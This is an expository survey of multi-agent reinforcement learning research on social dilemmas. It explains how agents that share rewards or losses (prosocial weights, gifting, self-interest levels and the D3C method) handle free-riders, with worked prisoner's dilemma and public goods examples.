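# Agents that learn how much of their reward to share or how altruistic to be

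## Social dilemmas, reward sharing and the free-rider problem

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. Each agent does what is best for itself, and as a result they often all end up with less than they could have had. Researchers have tried to fix this by making agents generous. A generous agent may count other agents' rewards as well as its own, or hand over some of its own reward. But others can take advantage of this generosity and give nothing back, so researchers have also studied agents that learn how generous to be and adjust the amount in response to what the others do.

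A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a small part of a game map, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. The agent learns to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for somewhat less. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a standard algorithm for this. One part of the network chooses actions, another predicts how much reward will follow, and the difference between prediction and outcome is used to update the network. An agent that trains with A2C on its own reward alone is the usual example of a selfish learner, which treats the other players as part of the environment.

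### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of villagers who can all log the same forest. Each villager profits from the trees they fell, but the forest degrades if everyone keeps felling. File-sharing networks have a similar problem with free-riders, users who download files but never upload any.

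The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first. One player's four possible payoffs are conventionally written R, S, T and P. Here R = 1 for mutual cooperation, S = −0.2 for cooperating alone, T = 1.2 for defecting alone and P = 0 for mutual defection.

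| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.2, 1.2 |
| Row defects | 1.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player 0.2 more reward than cooperating, whatever the other player does (1.2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.2 against a defector). If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

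Playing many rounds helps in principle, since a player can then reward or punish what its partner did earlier. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. But permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, and selfish learners tend to learn it. In 100-round games run by Kong and colleagues, A2C agents that could see the previous round's moves still converged to defection and a reward of 0.

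Definitions of a social dilemma differ in their details. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) require three conditions: the group's total reward rises whenever an agent switches to cooperation, each agent does better by defecting in at least some circumstances, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) accept either of two motives for defecting: fear, where defecting is better than being the lone cooperator, or greed, where exploiting cooperators is better than joining them. The prisoner's dilemma above has both motives, since an agent gains 0.2 by defecting in either case.

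In the Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who hunts it alone does badly, while foraging is always safe. Once both hunt the stag, neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and the players only have to reach it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that in the two-player game a single sufficiently altruistic agent can bring a selfish partner to that outcome. In games with greed, a selfish player still gains by defecting when the other cooperates, so an altruist can't rely on a partner's self-interest to sustain cooperation.

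Game theorists measure the damage that selfish play does with the price of anarchy. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, define it in terms of losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

price of anarchy = (total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium) ÷ (lowest possible total loss)

A price of anarchy of 1 means that selfish play wastes nothing. The strict definition requires positive losses, so to apply it to the prisoner's dilemma one can subtract every payoff from 2. The pair then loses a total of 2 under mutual cooperation and 4 under mutual defection, which gives a price of anarchy of 2. Subtracting from 1.5 instead gives totals of 1 and 3, and a price of anarchy of 3. Because the value depends on the constant chosen, it is safer to use it to guide improvement than as an absolute score. It is also intractable to compute exactly in most games, because doing so requires finding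 both the worst equilibrium and the best joint strategy. D3C, a method in which agents share losses, uses a local upper bound instead.

### Coins and Cleanup

Cooperation is hard for a learning agent mostly because it must discover, through thousands of small moves, which behavior counts as cooperating. Matrix games leave this out. Two grid worlds have become the standard test beds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, introduced Coins, a game in which two players, each with a colour, move around a 5×5 board where coins of both colours appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking a coin of one's own colour therefore adds 1 to the joint score and taking one of the other player's subtracts 1, so the joint score averages about zero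 if both players take every coin they see. Selfish learners did this, and each averaged 2 points a game when playing each other. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards left each other's coins alone and averaged 68.

Later work uses several versions of the game, and scores from different versions are not comparable. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) uses an 8×8 board, with the same contrast between selfish and prosocial agents. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) cuts the penalty from 2 points to 1, which makes theft much less destructive.

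In Cleanup, a game introduced by Hughes and colleagues, players earn 1 point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Apples grow only if the nearby river is clean enough, and waste builds up in it steadily. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow, so someone has to leave the orchard and clean the river, which earns no points. Each player does best by collecting apples while the others clean, but if everyone tries this, no apples grow.

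To check that Cleanup is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean, gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean, and compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators varied. The original version of Cleanup has five players, who can fine one another with a beam. Kong and colleagues use four players and no beams, and an agent must walk right up to the waste to remove it. Willis and colleagues use seven players.

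An agent can target a free-rider more easily in Coins than in Cleanup. Coins has two players, so an agent that retaliates by taking its partner's coins hurts only that partner. In Cleanup, a clean river benefits everyone, so an agent cannot stop cleaning for one free-rider without also stopping for the cooperators. To treat them differently, it needs another method, such as a fine or a payment.

### Two ways to be generous

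One way to make an agent generous is to change what it maximises. Peysakhovich and Lerer give an agent i with partner j the objective

U_i = (1 − α) R_i + α R_j

where R_i and R_j are the two players' rewards and α is the prosocial weight. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both players equally, and at 1 it ignores its own reward altogether. No reward changes hands. The game pays each player exactly what it did before, and the agent trains on a different number.

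This requires access to the other player's reward, which Kong and colleagues point out may be unavailable in realistic settings. Willis and colleagues (2023) add that the altruism comes from the designer, not the game, so an independent, self-interested agent might have no reason to adopt it.

The other way is a reward transfer, or gift, in which the agent gives up a fraction of its own reward to another agent. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) formalises this by adding gifting actions to a game and requiring that the resulting changes in payoff sum to zero. Such a scheme is called budget-balanced, since every unit received is one that another agent gave up. With many players, one can write the transfers as a mixing matrix. Row i lists the fractions of agent i's reward that go to each agent, including itself, and sums to 1. Column i lists the fractions of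 each agent's reward that agent i receives. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, the first agent bears 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of the second agent's and 0.5 of the third's.

If two players share to the same degree, both methods give them the same objectives. An agent that keeps a fraction s of its reward and receives a fraction 1 − s of its partner's maximises Peysakhovich and Lerer's objective with α = 1 − s. The methods differ when only one player is generous, which is the free-rider case.

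Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, Row gives Column a quarter of its payoff, including any losses, and Column gives nothing back. If Row cooperates, Column gets 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 by cooperating and 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15 by defecting. If Row defects, Column gets −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Column now does better by cooperating in both cases, even though it is still selfish.

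Row's own incentives hardly change, because it keeps three quarters of whatever it earns, and three quarters of 1.2 is still more than three quarters of 1. A gift therefore changes the recipient's incentives, while a prosocial weight changes only those of the agent that has it. If only one player gives, the giver could even be the one that defects. For gifts to make both players cooperate, both generally have to give. Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest fraction of their own reward that agents can keep while each still does better by cooperating.

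Whether an agent is free-riding depends on both what it does and how much reward it gives away, because an agent can be generous in one way and not the other. Kong and colleagues put one agent that had trained on the whole group's reward into Cleanup with three selfish A2C learners. It did all the cleaning and earned nothing while the others picked apples, so it helped them without transferring any reward. The opposite case is an agent that never cleans the river but gives part of its reward from apples to whoever does. It would look like a free-rider if contributions were measured only by the waste each agent removed. Kong and colleagues argue that it is not one, since the group needs pickers as well as cleaners, and they observed this division of labour among agents trained with LASE, their gifting method.

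### Weights set by hand

In the earlier designs, the researcher chose how generous each agent was. Some drew on social value orientation, a concept from psychology for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) expresses this preference as an angle, with 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for one that wants an equal split, and 90° for an altruist. The agent receives a penalty when the split between its own reward and the others' average doesn't match its angle.

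In Cleanup, uniform populations of selfish agents had a mean collective return of −9.9 (fines can push the total below zero), compared with 1.1 for 45° populations and 563.8 for altruistic ones. The 45° populations probably scored so low because the angle doesn't reflect how much agents earn, so five agents who all earn almost nothing fully satisfy a preference for equality.

Among the altruists, a small part of each population collected most of the reward. Mixed populations with an average angle of 75° did far better, at 1,938.5. The results suggest that making everyone as altruistic as possible is not the best fixed setting, although they varied a lot from run to run and there were only four uniform populations of each type.

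*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) used the angle to weight rewards directly, multiplying the agent's own reward by the angle's cosine and the others' average reward by its sine. The researchers still picked each agent's angle before training.

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the five-against-five video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in 2019. Its developers adjusted the reward-sharing weight by hand during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this weight, called "team spirit" and written τ. Each of the five heroes trained on (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. The developers raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 over the course of training, and from 0.3 to 0.8 in a later rerun.

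The heroes were ultimately meant to maximise the team's reward, but a shared reward is noisy early in training because a hero gets credit for things its teammates did. Sharing less of the reward at first let each hero learn the basics. The reduced sharing was not meant to prevent free-riding. All five heroes were on the same side and ran on copies of one network, so no hero had interests of its own that could lead it to exploit the sharing.

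### How a selfish learner exploits an altruist

An agent with a fixed prosocial weight of 0.5 that plays the prisoner's dilemma with a selfish learner will cooperate whatever the learner does, because it values each outcome at the average of the two players' payoffs. If the learner cooperates, the agent values cooperating at 1 and defecting at (1.2 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the learner defects, the agent values cooperating at (−0.2 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5 and defecting at 0.

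The selfish learner, paired with an altruist that always cooperates, gets 1 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, so it learns to defect. From then on, the learner receives 1.2 per round and the altruist receives −0.2.

The altruist acts correctly under its own objective, because the pair earns a total of 1 per round when it cooperates and would earn 0 if it defected too. But they could earn 2 if the partner cooperated too, and the altruist's behaviour gives the partner no reason to change. Increasing the altruist's prosocial weight does not help, because the altruist already cooperates every round.

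Defectors also exploit unconditional cooperators in Coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less against a defector than another defector would have. When they trained a new selfish agent against a fixed cooperator, it learned to steal the cooperator's coins. Peysakhovich and Lerer qualify their Stag Hunt result with a similar warning that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

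### Three tests

This evidence suggests that a generous agent needs a way to make its generosity depend on its partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich took their criteria for a good strategy from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such a strategy is nice (it starts by cooperating), provokable (it resists exploitation) and forgiving (it tries to return to mutual cooperation).

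Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) is an agent built for Coins. It first learns one cooperative and one selfish policy. During play it keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by defecting. When the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for long enough to wipe out the gain, then goes back to cooperating. Experiments compared it with, among others, a "grim" strategy that defects forever once the partner first departs from the cooperative policy.

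| Strategy in Coins | Score against its own kind | Score against a defector, relative to a defector's | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

amTFT has no adjustable prosocial weight and gives no gifts. It switches between two ready-made policies, and it needs estimates of how its partner's reward depends on the partner's actions. Still, it sets a useful standard for agents that learn how much to share, and three questions carry over to them.

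The first question is whether the agent stops giving to a free-rider. The middle column of scores measures this for actions in Coins. For agents that share reward, the measure has to cover gifts as well as actions, because an agent in Cleanup might give a free-rider less reward but keep cleaning the river for it.

The second test is whether the agent keeps cooperating with prosocial peers. An agent can pass the first test by never giving anything to anyone, as the defector's row shows, so it must pass both to show selective withdrawal, which means cutting generosity to free-riders while keeping it toward cooperators. Many experiments rely on self-play, in which all the agents use the same learning method. Good results in self-play show that an agent can cooperate with others that learn the same way, but not how it would treat a free-rider or a cooperator with a different design.

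The third is whether the agent resumes cooperation when a defector reforms. Forgiveness matters even among cooperative agents, because learned policies are imprecise and an agent will sometimes mistake another's harmless move for defection. A grim player never cooperates again after such an error, and two grim players in Coins ended up with the same 2 points as two defectors. Madhushani and colleagues tested their agents with a partner that starts by defecting and switches to tit-for-tat only after the other player has defected against it. An unconditional altruist never triggers the switch, so an agent has to stop cooperating first and then recognize when to start again.

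## How much reward must be shared before cooperation pays

An agent that adjusts its generosity must share enough that its partners no longer gain by defecting, but not so much that a free-rider collects the surplus. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure the sharing required with the self-interest level, the largest share of its reward that each agent can keep without making defection worthwhile. The price of anarchy measures only the welfare lost to selfish behaviour, not how much sharing would prevent that loss.

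### When everyone shares equally

In the simplest version, each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and splits the rest evenly among the other n − 1. After these transfers, agent i has

r′_i = s r_i + ((1 − s) ÷ (n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The symmetrical self-interest level is the value of s below which every agent does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, defecting gains a player 0.2 and reduces its partner's reward by 1.2. With sharing, the player keeps only 0.2s of that gain and bears 1.2(1 − s) of its partner's loss. The two are equal at s = 6/7, so cooperating is better once each player gives away more than a seventh of its reward. Willis and colleagues use a harsher prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gains 1 and reduces the partner's reward by 3, so the level is 3/4.

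Unlike the price of anarchy, the level stays the same if one adds a constant to every payoff. It also never falls below 1/n. At s = 1/n each agent receives an equal share of the group's total, and cooperating always raises that total under the paper's definition of a social dilemma, so cooperating is in each agent's interest. Agents therefore need to share little when the level is near 1 and must pool almost everything when it is near 1/n. Playing a known, finite number of rounds doesn't reduce the sharing needed. No later rewards depend on the last round, so agents must share enough to make cooperating worthwhile in that round alone, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

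Apt and Schäfer (2011) had asked a similar question in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add a fraction of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff and look for the smallest fraction at which the best outcome for the group is a Nash equilibrium. The Stag Hunt meets this requirement with no extra incentive, although a hunter who expects the other to forage will still forage. Willis and colleagues set a stronger requirement, that cooperation be the better choice even then, and their version of the Stag Hunt has a level of 2/3.

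### Games that look alike

Equal sharing can be wasteful because some of the shared reward goes to agents whose behaviour doesn't affect the giver. The general self-interest level allows each agent to choose whom to share with. In each mixing matrix that makes cooperation worthwhile for every agent, the least self-interested agent keeps some fraction of its own reward. The general level is the largest such fraction across all these matrices.

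Willis and colleagues show the difference with two three-player versions of their prisoner's dilemma. In both, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator creates 3 for others. The symmetrical version splits the 3 between the two co-players, while the cyclical version gives it all to the next player around a ring. If each player keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally, a cooperator gets back (1 − s)/2 of the 3 in either game, so both have a symmetrical level of 3/5. But in the ring, each player can give everything it shares to the one player whose cooperation helps it. Sharing a quarter is then enough, because a cooperator gets back a quarter of 3, which equals the three quarters of 1 it would keep by defecting. The general level therefore rises to 3/4 in the ring but stays at 3/5 in the symmetrical game.

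The gap widens as the group grows. The table lists the largest fraction of its reward that each player can keep, calculated from these payoffs with Willis and colleagues' formulas.

| Who benefits when a player cooperates | Who receives the gifts | 3 players | 10 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | Everyone equally | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| One neighbour | Only the player who helps the giver | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
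| Everyone equally | Everyone equally (no other pattern does better) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Players have to give away 97% of their reward in a group of 100 where everyone affects everyone equally, but only 25% in a ring of 100, the same as in a pair. Games between these extremes behave more like the ring. If everyone affects everyone but the effect halves with each step of distance, the share players can keep falls only to 3/7 as the group grows, because each player only needs to give to its two nearest neighbours. The share can fall much further if one player is very well connected. If a single "tycoon" plays the game with each of the others, who don't affect one another, the tycoon must divide what it gives among all of them, and the share it can keep falls as fast as in the fully mixed group.

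The fall in mixed groups also depends on the benefit being fixed at 3, so each player receives less as the group grows. If a cooperator instead gave a fixed amount to every other player, the total benefit would grow with the group and the required share would stay the same. Whether cooperation is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of a cooperator's benefit reaches agents who give it something in return, rather than on group size itself.

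A linear program finds the best mixing matrix for a small matrix game with no convenient pattern. It maximises the smallest fraction of reward that any agent keeps, while ensuring that no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others choose. In one irregular three-player game, Willis and colleagues found a symmetrical level of 0.364 and a general level of 0.487. The number of combinations of choices doubles with each added player, and their solver's running time rose from 0.02 seconds with 8 players to 86 seconds with 17.

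### Estimates for Cleanup and other grid worlds

In their 2025 extension to Markov games (games with many steps and a state that the players' actions change), Willis and colleagues compare agents with a benchmark, because a grid world has no single "cooperate" move whose payoff they could check. The benchmark is the total reward that agents collect when each trains on an equal share of the group's reward. The self-interest level is the largest s at which agents together collect about this much.

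They first train one agent alone and then add players one at a time, with each agent still learning from its own reward, which usually leaves the group with selfish habits. They then lower s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. At the first step, agents count their own reward 20 times as heavily as a co-player's, and at the last they count both equally. The selfish start makes the test harder because sharing has to move agents out of a bad equilibrium as well as keep them in a good one. After five runs, they use a statistical test to find the largest s whose average total reward is not significantly below the best.

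The method gave these results in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games:

| Environment | Players | Estimated self-interest level | Total reward just above the level and at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 295 and 540 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,173 and 4,613 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None (not a social dilemma) | |

In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left in a patch, and a bare patch never recovers. Groups of two to four agents learned restraint without any sharing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. For a group of seven to learn restraint, each agent had to give away about 70% of its reward. Even then, an agent weighs its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as any one co-player's, because the share it gives away is split among six others.

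The Cleanup estimate is less secure. The total was lower at s = 0.29 than at 0.25, but the p-value was 0.06, which is significant only at the test's cut-off of 0.10. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Cleanup would have had the same range as Commons Harvest. The change in behaviour is easier to interpret. Before sharing, three players cleaned the river at the start of an episode and left once apples appeared. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full time and got all its reward from the other players.

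Sharing reward did not improve the total in Externality Mushrooms, although the game resembles a public goods problem. Players can eat mushrooms that reward only themselves or mushrooms that reward the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and Willis and colleagues found that a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everyone equally. Agents that started in the full group never learned this and settled on mushrooms that rewarded only themselves. A low score among selfish learners is therefore weak evidence of a social dilemma, because the agents may have failed to learn what was in their own interest.

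The estimates describe how much sharing it takes to move a group out of selfish habits, and a group with a better starting point may need less. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, sharing slightly less than the estimated level also produced cooperation, although more slowly. Full pooling did slightly worse than sharing at the estimated level in both games. The researchers suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward can tell more easily which of its actions led to reward.

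Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested equal sharing in nine grid worlds. They varied the weight an agent gives a co-player's reward relative to its own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (full pooling). They tried only five weights (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and counted the smallest that reached 95% of the best return as the weight needed. In Cleanup, the best weight was 0.5, which for seven players means keeping a quarter of one's own reward (s = 0.25). That weight gave a return of 1,780, against 970 with full pooling and nothing without sharing. Coins also needed 0.5, which for two players means keeping two thirds. Coop Mining, where players can mine iron alone or richer gold together, needed only 0.25. Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when a player hands them to someone else, needed full pooling, and lowering the weight to 0.75 cut the return from 505 to 342.

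The two sets of results disagree about Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a weight of 0.4, while Guo and colleagues needed full pooling in the open version of the game. Their layouts and criteria differ, and a weight of 0.75 narrowly missed the 95% mark (393 against 420). An estimated level is best read as specific to both the game and the way agents are trained in it.

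### A public goods game with free-riders

All these thresholds assume that everyone shares. Under reward exchange, even a defector shares its reward, which is why cooperating is worthwhile against defectors. A full free-rider neither contributes nor shares, and a small public goods game shows how much difference that makes. The 0.5 threshold for a group in which everyone shares follows from published formulas. The other figures were calculated for this reference.

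Four players start with 1 each and can put it into a pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If all contribute, each ends with 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A player that contributes 1 gets back 0.5, so it loses 0.5 and each of the other three gains 0.5.

Suppose all four keep a fraction s and spread the rest evenly. A contributor bears 0.5s of its own loss. It receives (1 − s)/3 of each co-player's gain, and the three gains add up to 1.5, so it gets back 0.5(1 − s). Contributing pays when

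0.5(1 − s) > 0.5s, that is, when s < 0.5

This agrees with Willis and colleagues' rule that s must be below the multiplier divided by the number of players, here 2/4. Apt and Schäfer's formula gives the same threshold, at which each player counts its own payoff three times as heavily as another's. In a group of eight, Willis and colleagues' rule would lower the threshold to 0.25, but the price of anarchy, calculated from payoffs, would remain 2.

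Suppose one player shares and contributes nothing, while the other three still share with everyone. Each 1 contributed still gives the free-rider 0.5, but none of that comes back to the contributor. Only two co-players return anything, so contributing is worthwhile when (1 − s)/3 > 0.5s, or s < 0.4. With two free-riders, only one co-player returns anything, and the condition becomes (1 − s)/6 > 0.5s, or s < 0.25. The more free-riders there are, the more generous the remaining sharers must be.

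If the three sharers stop giving to the free-rider and split their gifts equally among themselves, each receives (1 − s)/2 of two gains of 0.5. The condition is again 0.5(1 − s) > 0.5s, so the threshold returns to 0.5. The next table also shows what each player ends with if all the sharers contribute and s is at the threshold.

| Group | Who receives gifts | Contributing pays when s is below | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
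|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sharers | Everyone | 0.5 | 2 | – |
| 3 sharers, 1 free-rider | Everyone | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 3 sharers, 1 free-rider | Sharers only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 sharers, 2 free-riders | Everyone | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 sharers, 2 free-riders | Sharers only | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Contributors do better when they exclude free-riders from their gifts. With one free-rider, exclusion raises the contributors' payoff from 1.2 to 1.5 and lets them keep more of their own reward. Sharing with everyone is worst with two free-riders, when the sharers end with 0.5, half of what they would have had if nobody had contributed. Each sharer still gains by contributing, given the gifts they have committed to, so an agent that checked only whether it would gain from its next contribution would miss the problem.

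But the excluded player still has a reason to free-ride, because it ends with 2.5 and would end with 2 if it joined. Its advantage comes from its share of the pot, which the contributors can't take away even if they withhold their gifts. As in Cleanup, an agent that stops its gifts to the free-rider still supports it by contributing.

### The smallest group worth joining

In the last row of the table, only two players contribute, and each contributes 1 and gets back 1. The pair gains nothing, and only the free-riders benefit. Sharing can't change this, because it only moves reward between the two contributors. The threshold of 0.5 means little here, since a player who keeps less than half counts the partner's reward more heavily than their own. A coalition needs at least three contributors for its members to come out ahead.

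McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, give a general rule for the coalition size at which members break even: divide the cost of contributing by the benefit that one contribution brings to each player. Kolstad (2011), in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives an equivalent formula. Here the break-even size is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so a strict gain requires a third member.

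The minimum size gives members of a three-player coalition a reason to stay. If one leaves, the other two no longer gain by contributing, and if they stop, the leaver ends with 1 instead of 1.5. The fourth player has no such reason to contribute, because the other three still gain by contributing without it. This suggests that three contributors and one free-rider could be a stable outcome even among agents that respond sensibly to one another.

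Whether such coalitions form also depends on what the players care about. In laboratory experiments by McEvoy and Stranlund, people formed profitable coalitions less often when free-riders would earn more relative to members, with the required size held constant. By contrast, Kolstad finds that concern for the group's total payoff makes smaller coalitions viable. An agent trained to dislike inequality may therefore refuse a coalition that an agent trained to maximize the group's total payoff would join.

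Cleanup also requires a minimum number of cleaners, which depends on how fast waste builds up. In the version Willis and colleagues used, at least two agents had to clean at once to reduce the pollution, and in Guo and colleagues' version, apples grew only with at least three cooperators. If too many agents stop cleaning in response to a free-rider, the remaining cleaners gain nothing from their work.

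### Choosing the level and keeping to it

A self-interest level specifies how much sharing would be sufficient, but not how agents would come to choose that level or why they would keep to it. Willis and colleagues assume that agents can make binding agreements before play. They leave enforcement open, with legal contracts and self-executing computer code among the possibilities. They also concede that signing isn't always rational. In their version of Chicken, a game where each player wants to defect only if the other cooperates, a player that expects its opponent to cooperate without an agreement can get 4 by defecting, but only 3 under the agreement.

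The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that unilateral commitments to make payments also fail to bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language-model agents, cites this result and therefore has each agent propose a contract. The agents then choose one by approval voting.

Agents that learn how much to share while they play usually have no such contract, so they can also learn to stop sharing. Suppose all four players in the public goods game contribute and each keeps just under half of its reward. If one player stops both sharing and contributing, it ends each round with about 3.25 instead of 2, as long as the others keep sharing and contributing. But contributing no longer benefits the other three unless they each keep less than 0.4 of their reward or stop sharing with the free-rider.

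## D3C: agents that share losses to reduce the price of anarchy

D3C (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise) is a learning method in which agents search for a suitable amount of sharing on their own, without first calculating a self-interest level. Each agent starts out almost entirely selfish and, as it learns to play, adjusts how much of its loss it passes to each of the others. Gemp and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, released the method in 2020 and published it in 2022.

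D3C changes the agents' incentives because a better way of learning is sometimes no help. In one of Gemp and colleagues' examples, each of two players chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and player i has the loss

f_i = x_i² + 1 ÷ (x_j² + κ)

where j is the other player and κ is a small constant. Player i controls only the first term, so it chooses 0. If both players do this, each has a loss of 1/κ, which is 10 when κ = 0.1. If both chose about 0.95, each would lose only 1.9. Some learning methods, known as opponent shaping, try to escape such traps by predicting how the other learner will react. They fail here, because neither player's choice changes what is best for the other.

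The simplest way to change the incentives is to have every agent minimise the group's total loss, but an agent that is already doing well has little reason to agree to that. Minimising the total also gives agents no reason to prefer one strategy to another in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the total never changes. Gemp and colleagues therefore wanted agents that compromise only when selfish play goes badly, and do so without a central coordinator whose failure would stop the whole system.

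### What an agent controls and what it trains on

Suppose there are n agents with losses f_1 to f_n. D3C replaces these with mixed losses, f^A = Aᵀf, where A is the mixing matrix and Aᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Written out, agent i trains on

f_i^A = A_1i f_1 + A_2i f_2 + … + A_ni f_n

Agent i controls row i of the matrix, and that row divides agent i's loss among the group. Each row sums to 1, so the mixed losses add up to the original total, which makes the scheme budget-balanced. No weight can be negative, so agents cannot learn weights that reward one agent for another's loss.

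However, the weights in agent i's objective form column i, and agent i chooses only one of them, the share A_ii of its own loss that it keeps. The other agents choose the rest. In the earlier example, where an agent bears 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of a second agent's and 0.5 of a third's, the agent chose only the 0.9. It passes the remaining 0.1 of its own loss to the others and cannot refuse the losses they pass to it.

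An agent can therefore give others a stake in its own results, but it can't make itself care about theirs. Sharing a reward is a gift, but sharing a loss leaves the recipient worse off at first, and Gemp and colleagues describe that transfer as stealing. The recipient now gets a signal about what harms the other agent, but it can't opt out.

Gemp and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, in which each agent decides how much of the others' losses to take on. This is closer to choosing one's own prosocial weight. It should work in theory, but the agents made little progress on the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers dropped it.

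### From smooth games to a rule for each agent

Ideally, the agents would choose the matrix that gives the mixed game the lowest price of anarchy. Computing that number exactly is intractable, but a learning agent only visits a small part of the game. Gemp and colleagues therefore define a local price of anarchy on the line between the agents' current joint strategy x and the joint strategy x′ they reach after one small learning step of size Δt. The local price of anarchy is the total loss at the worst equilibrium on that line, divided by the lowest total loss on it.

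To bound this ratio, they use the theory of smooth games. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

sum over players i of C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s)

Here C_i is player i's cost and C is the total cost. The left side adds up the cost each player would have if it alone switched from its strategy in s to its strategy in s*. If λ and μ are small, the other players' choices can do only limited harm to a player who switches.

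Smoothness bounds the price of anarchy. Let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome for the group. No player gains by switching away from s, so C(s) is no larger than the sum on the left of the smoothness inequality, which is at most λC(s*) + μC(s). If μ is less than 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

Gemp and colleagues apply the smoothness condition to the strategies before and after a learning step. If agent i alone went back to its old strategy, it would undo a step down its own slope, and its loss would rise by about Δt times the square of that slope. This lets them write the condition in quantities that each agent can measure. They then give each agent its own λ and μ and solve for the pair with the lowest ratio, which gives

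ρ_i = 1 + Δt × max(0, d/dt log f_i^A + (squared slope of f_i^A) ÷ (μ̄ f_i^A))

The first term in the brackets is the proportional rate at which agent i's mixed loss changes while everyone learns. The second term is a correction that gets smaller as the user chooses a larger constant μ̄. The largest ρ_i is an upper bound on the local price of anarchy, up to an error of order Δt². If the correction is negligible, the bound is 1 when every agent's loss is falling, and otherwise exceeds 1 by the largest proportional rise in any agent's loss.

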